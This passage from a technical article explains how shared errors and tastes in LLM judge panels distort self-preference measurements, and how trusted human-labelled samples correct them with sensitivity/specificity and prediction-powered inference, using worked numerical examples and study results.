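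1. For each multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions, c_obs, is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option according to its probabilities.
2. Calculate c_exp, the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.
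3. Compute (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

For example, two models that each give the right option an average probability of 80%, on questions with ten options, would agree 64.4% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.106/0.356, or about 0.30.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects answer quality, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as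 right, and only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

The accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice version and the judges' scores from the free-text one, so the control is imperfect and the answers may still differ in quality. The likely explanation is that a judge accepts a wrong answer it believes, whoever wrote it. An outside judge therefore favors contestants that share its mistakes, even though it wrote none of the answers. If a panel's mistakes resemble those of the judge's opponent, the panel underrates the judge's own answers, which makes the judge appear to favor itself.

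### Tastes that unrelated models share

Judges can also share preferences. An early example is the preference for easily predicted text described in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The 2024 study compared models' choices with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, grouping the pairs by how much more predictable one answer was than the other. Most of the open models tested chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. For most of them, the effect was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was their own, so excluding the models that wrote the answers from a panel wouldn't remove it.

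The same study suggests giving a judge less weight on text it predicts easily. That can work only where judges differ in which text they predict easily. Awuni and colleagues found such differences between model families, but conventional phrasing that is common in every model's training data would presumably keep its advantage with all of them.

Formatting is a clearer case. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Other tests paired an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer version minus the share for the other version.

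| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The five judges' preference for length averages only 0.18, because some prefer longer responses and others prefer shorter ones. Their preference for formatting averages 0.53, and no mix of these judges would cancel it. People seem to have a weaker preference for formatting. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

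The human sample is small, and formatting probably matters less when one answer is clearly better. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so appearance alone didn't determine their choices. But reference labels matter most when two answers are close, which is when a shared taste in formatting can decide the verdict. If the judge being tested has the same taste, it cancels out in the DBG score. A fair judge that writes in plain prose, however, looks biased toward itself.

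### When the judged model is stronger than the panel

All these problems are harder to detect when the judged model knows more than any member of the panel. Dorner and colleagues show how badly labels can fail in this case, using an example in which one model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the key. That model is right on 80% of the questions. Three stronger models are right on all of those and some of the rest.

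| True accuracy | Agreement with the weaker model's key |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% |

The weaker model's answer key is wrong on 20% of the questions, and a stronger model loses a point each time it gets one of these right. The weaker model would score 100%, and the ranking is exactly reversed.

The proof requires the stronger models to be right wherever the weaker one is, which is only roughly true in practice. This came close to holding in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved with web access. An answer key made by the other agents would have counted against Astra on the problems that only Astra solved.

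The pattern also appears in milder form when no model is strictly better. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge on the first leaderboard, treating its answers as the key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which shared many of the judge's mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU correctly, to label answers by the ten best models of mid-2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

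A panel member doesn't always need to be able to solve a problem to recognize the better of two solutions. A reader can find a flaw in a proof without being able to write a correct one, and can prefer one travel post to another without being a good travel writer. Limited ability therefore affects judging less than answering, but it still affects judging. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with experts much less on the questions it had answered incorrectly.

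A panel's good record with earlier models does not guarantee a good one with later models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to judge answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems, using answers from older models that solved 17 to 26% of the problems. Under each of three training methods, every judge was less accurate on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50%. General-purpose models used as judges without such training may lose less accuracy, but a panel's accuracy should still be measured on answers from the models under test.

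In a self-preference test, a label from a weaker panel records which answer its members find convincing. Suppose a strong model writes a correct but unfamiliar argument, and its opponent repeats a common misconception that the whole panel shares. The panel prefers the opponent's answer, so when the strong model votes for its own, the test counts the vote as harmful self-preference. If such items make up 10% of the test and the panel is right on the rest, a perfect judge appears to have 10 points of bias.

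Agreement within a panel can't reveal shared errors, because the votes look the same whether the members are all right or all wrong. Researchers who treat agreement as accuracy are assuming that the members' errors are independent. In the DBG experiments, two panel members typically agreed on about 84% of items. If their errors were independent and equally common, each member would be right 91% of the time and the majority 98%. But the panel agreed with people on only 74% of items. Human mistakes alone would explain that gap only if people were wrong about a quarter of the time.

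*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies try two versions of something on real users. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion. Judges that differed in model or in prompt agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the test results.

When two panel members choose different answers and one answer is truly better, one of the members is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 16% means that their error rates add up to at least 16%. Agreement sets no upper limit on their errors, because members can make the same mistakes. The most suspicious items are therefore those on which a strong judge contradicts a unanimous panel. These items include both the judge's worst favoritism and the panel's shared mistakes, and adding votes from similar models can't separate the two.

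## Checking and correcting model labels with a trusted sample

To separate favoritism from a panel's shared mistakes, researchers need verdicts from people or, on verifiable tasks, from an answer key or a proof checker. Labeling every item this way would make the panel unnecessary, so researchers label only a small random sample, called the trusted sample. By comparing the panel's verdicts with these labels, they can estimate its error rates and correct its totals. But a researcher who knows that a panel is wrong on 20% of items still can't tell which labels outside the sample are wrong.

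The sample should be random. As with rechecking an answer key, looking only at disputed items would give a misleading error rate.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The rates p and q in the previous section have standard names. The share of A's real wins that a panel recognizes (p) is its sensitivity, and the share of A's real losses that it recognizes (q) is its specificity. In the earlier example both were 0.8, and the panel reported a true win rate of 70% as 62%. A researcher who knows both rates can solve for the true win rate:

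true win rate = (reported win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and it gives the fraction of a real difference that appears in the judge's scores. J can be low even if a judge seems competent. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. They recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% has a J of 0.21. It would give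 a model whose feedback is right half the time a score of about 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time about 94%, so a real gap of 40 points would shrink to about 8.

### The uncertainty that the correction adds

Researchers have to estimate the two rates from the trusted sample, and any error in the estimates carries over into the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the result, which is the square of its standard error:

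variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − w)² · q(1 − q)/m₀ + w² · p(1 − p)/m₁] / J².

Here r is the win rate the panel reports on n items, w is the corrected win rate, and p and q are the sensitivity and specificity. The trusted sample contains m₁ real wins and m₀ real losses. Adding model labels reduces only the first term. Dividing by J² makes all three terms larger, and much larger if the judge is poor.

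Suppose the panel labels 5,000 items and people label another 200, of which A wins 140 and loses 60. The three terms are about 0.00005, 0.00024 and 0.00056, and J² is 0.36. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 9.5 points. The panel's uncorrected figure has a margin of only 1.3 points, but it is centered on the wrong value. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations for each of 21 true accuracy rates. For most of these rates, intervals around the uncorrected figure almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

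However, the human labels on the 200 items already give an estimate of A's win rate with a standard error of 3.2 points, so in this example the researcher would do better to ignore the panel. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is worthwhile. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even with unlimited model labels and a true win rate of 50%. When both are 0.9, the correction helps for win rates between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

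Small trusted samples can leave a comparison undecided. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each side of a comparison separately, with 48 trusted items per side, reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected difference included zero.

The formula can also give impossible results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports 35 corrected accuracy figures for judge models, and 30 of them exceed 100%. Such results suggest that the error rates don't fit the data. For example, if a panel does better than guessing and has a sensitivity of 80%, its reported win rate can exceed 80% only by chance.

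### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference corrects the panel's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for machine predictions of any kind, with a small set of trusted data to measure the effect of prediction errors. For a win rate, the estimate is

panel's win rate on the many items + (people's win rate − panel's win rate, both on the trusted items).

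Suppose the panel gives A a 62% win rate on the 5,000 items. On the 200 trusted items, people give A 146 wins (73%) and the panel gives it 130 (65%). The panel's figure is 8 points too low on the trusted items, so the corrected win rate is 62 + 8 = 70%. The panel's labels are useful here because they put A 3 points higher on the trusted items than on the 5,000, which suggests that the trusted sample happened to favor A slightly.

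Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that simplifies to

variance = r(1 − r)/n + [e − (w − r)²]/m,

where e is the panel's overall error rate and m is the number of trusted items. With a true win rate of 70% and an error rate of 20%, this is 0.2356/5,000 + (0.2 − 0.0064)/200, or about 0.00102. The standard error is 3.2 points, hardly better than with the human labels alone. The panel errs so often that estimating its average error takes nearly as many labels as estimating the win rate directly.

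With a worse panel, the estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the panel's labels a weight λ:

people's win rate on the trusted items + λ × (panel's win rate on the many items − panel's win rate on the trusted items).

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the panel's labels. The best weight in this example is about 0.51, which gives 73 + 0.51 × (62 − 65), or about 71.5%. That is further from the truth than the original 70% in this sample, but the weighted estimate is closer on average.

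| Method, with 5,000 panel labels and 200 trusted labels | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's win rate, uncorrected | 0.7 points, around a value 8 points too low | ±1.3 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 3.2 points | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.9 points | ±9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 2.7 points | ±5.3 points |

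With the best weight, the estimate using the 200 trusted labels is as precise as one from about 290 trusted labels without the panel. A better panel would help far more. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, even the unweighted method would have a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as about 720 trusted labels would give without the panel.

A trusted sample of 200 can expose a badly wrong panel, but these margins are too wide for it to confirm a small self-preference bias. In the earlier example, the panel's errors gave a perfectly fair judge a DBG score of 8 points. The correction removes that false score on average but leaves a margin of about 5 points, which is larger than most of the bigger judges' DBG scores.

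Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 640 trusted labels with the panel's help and about 900 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning sample sizes and warns that researchers who count predictions as trusted labels will collect too few real ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 trusted labels for reporting any result, because the method performs poorly with very few, but precise results require many more.

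Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. But prediction-powered inference depends on the trusted items having the same mix of wins and losses as the rest. If researchers deliberately chose 100 wins and 100 losses, a panel with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 would make 20 errors in each direction. These errors would cancel out, so prediction-powered inference would leave the wrong figure of 62% unchanged. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 70%, because it estimates the error rates on wins and losses separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since researchers often collect trusted items earlier than the answers they want to evaluate, or in a different way. It still requires the two error rates to be the same in the trusted items as in the rest.

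### Separate corrections for each author and task

That requirement fails if a judge is more lenient toward some authors than others, as a judge with self-preference is. Suppose a judge marks single answers from itself and another model as good or bad, and 60% of each model's answers are truly good. It passes 90% of the good answers from either author, but 40% of its own bad answers and only 20% of the other model's. A researcher who pools the two authors' answers in one trusted sample would find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that it overstates the share of good answers by an average of 6 percentage points.

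| Share of good answers | Judge's own | Other model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| According to the judge | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| After subtracting the pooled average error | 64% | 56% | 8 points |
| After correcting with pooled sensitivity and specificity | 66.7% | 53.3% | 13.3 points |
| After correcting each author separately | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Subtracting the same error from both authors' scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, so all the self-preference remains. Correcting with pooled sensitivity and specificity widens the gap, because the formula divides it by J, which is 0.6 here. Using a separate trusted sample for each author removes the gap and also measures the favoritism directly, as the difference between passing 40% of one author's bad answers and 20% of the other's.

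*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
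| One sensitivity and specificity correction for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity corrections | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Separate prediction-powered inference, with weights | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction pointed firmly in the wrong direction. The separate sensitivity and specificity corrections had intervals about 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead.

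The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Family preference doesn't explain the gap, because both judges underrated Gemma 3, including the one from its own family. A judge can therefore need different corrections for two models even if it is related to neither.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each author and the difference between them, with intervals, before applying a shared correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when the interval for the difference includes zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero with both judges and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

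Tasks need separate samples for the same reason. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J for Gemma 3's answers was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology, so using one subject's error rates to correct the other's results would have introduced large errors. Comparing ten models on five tasks would require 50 trusted samples, or 10,000 labels if each sample contains 200. Methods that combine information across groups may require fewer labels. For instance, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to build error rates into the estimate, with a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output.

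### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even unlimited labels from the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. A researcher who would need 1,000 trusted labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong and that the trusted items are a random sample. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. It covers any correction that is right on average and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.

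Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased correction of a judge's labels with a trusted sample is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The benefit of that method depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Combined with the judge's labels, each trusted label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used alone. They also show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

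Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 900. If the judge catches 60 of the model's 100 failures, it misses 40. Its other 60 mistakes must be correct answers that it marked as failures, so half of the 120 answers it marked as failures were correct. The share is still half if the judge catches more or fewer failures, because its mistakes total 100 and each additional catch replaces a miss with a false alarm. A less accurate judge that caught the same number of failures would raise more false alarms.

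With 60 catches, each trusted label is worth about 1.3 labels. If the judge catches all 100 failures and raises 100 false alarms, the value rises to 1.8, and it approaches 2 only as the model's failures become rare. High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings, because a judge that marks every answer as correct would also be right on 900 questions but would save no labels.

The limit is even lower if the evaluated model gets right every question the judge gets right, as in the earlier example of a reversed ranking. In that case, if the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, each trusted label is worth at most 1.125 trusted labels used alone.

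For comparisons between two answers, the model's "score" is its win rate, and the limit applies only if that rate is at least as high as the judge's rate of agreement with the truth. The limit therefore doesn't apply when two models are evenly matched and the judge is right 90% of the time. If that judge is wrong equally often on wins and losses, each trusted label is worth almost 2.8 trusted labels used without the judge.

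Larger savings have been rare. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU and MT-bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the gain somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger. Savings can be larger if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

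### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the trusted labels as true. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If human labels are wrong at random on 10% of items and model A's true win rate is 70%, the human labels will put it at 66%. A corrected panel will also give 66%, and collecting more labels of the same quality will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Errors in an answer key have a similar effect.

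Researchers usually check human labels by measuring agreement between raters. Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts. A lower value may mean that the raters were careless, and better instructions and more raters should then help. But it may also mean that the questions have several defensible answers, which raters won't agree on however careful they are.

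*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of variation in ratings. Raters may interpret the question differently, make mistakes, or find several options reasonable but have to pick one. The third cause can produce a misleading label even if nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a request for advice. 30% think only answer A is a reasonable choice, 10% think only B is, and 60% think either is. If the raters in the last group must choose and three-quarters of them pick B because it is shorter, B wins by 55% to 45%. The gold label becomes B, although three times as many raters think only A is reasonable as think only B is. If the raters could instead mark every reasonable choice, 90% would accept A and 70% would accept B.

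In a self-preference test, a judge that wrote answer A and voted for it would seem to have voted against the better answer. The correction methods have the same problem, because they move the panel's figures toward the results of the forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. They selected the best judge once by the usual method, agreement with a single gold label, and once by a method that allowed several reasonable ratings. The judge selected by the usual method performed as much as 34% worse than the other. The test covered one task and five judges, so the size of the loss may differ for other tasks and judges, but toxicity, like helpfulness, is typical of the qualities that developers ask models to judge.

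Researchers can tell carelessness from real disagreement by showing raters some items again, with time to reconsider. This should remove most slips and leave the considered differences. Averaging or a majority vote makes sense for slips, especially on questions of fact. Researchers should keep the disagreement if careful raters stand by different answers, if the instructions allow more than one reading, or if different groups of users want different things. They can let raters mark several options or a tie, and report the share of raters who chose each verdict.

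Disputed items can provide evidence of self-preference. A judge's vote for its own answer is defensible on any one of them. But if the judge chooses its own answer on 38 of 40 such items, while unrelated judges choose those same answers on about 20, that suggests favoritism or at least an unusual taste. Majority labels would hide this pattern by marking some of the judge's votes as correct and the others as mistakes.

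### What a study should disclose

Google published guidance on auditing model judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance recommends scoring the same output repeatedly to test the judge's consistency, measuring agreement with human experts beyond chance, and comparing several judges.

The human check matters most for reference labels, because models can share mistakes. Raw agreement is not enough for this check. If 95% of the answers in a test are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that their kappas on MT-bench were 33 to 41 points below their raw agreement.

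Other recent work recommends disclosing more about the labels themselves. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) calls for results on separate parts of the dataset, tests for known biases, estimates of how far judges' errors depend on one another, and a record of the judging procedure. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a model evaluates other models' output or labels other text. Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics. For a study of self-preference, these recommendations and the problems described above suggest disclosing at least the following:

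- the exact models and prompts behind the reference labels, and any known links between those models and the judged ones
- the number of trusted items for each author and task, and how the researchers chose them
- the panel's sensitivity, specificity and J for each author, with intervals, and how often its members were wrong together
- whether the published figures are raw or corrected, by which method, and whether authors shared a correction
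- how many people rated each item, whether they could choose a tie or several answers, how far they agreed beyond chance, and how the researchers settled disagreements
- the individual labels, so that others can remove a panel member or apply a different correction.

If J is low, or differs clearly between authors, Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims instead of choosing the method with the most favorable result.
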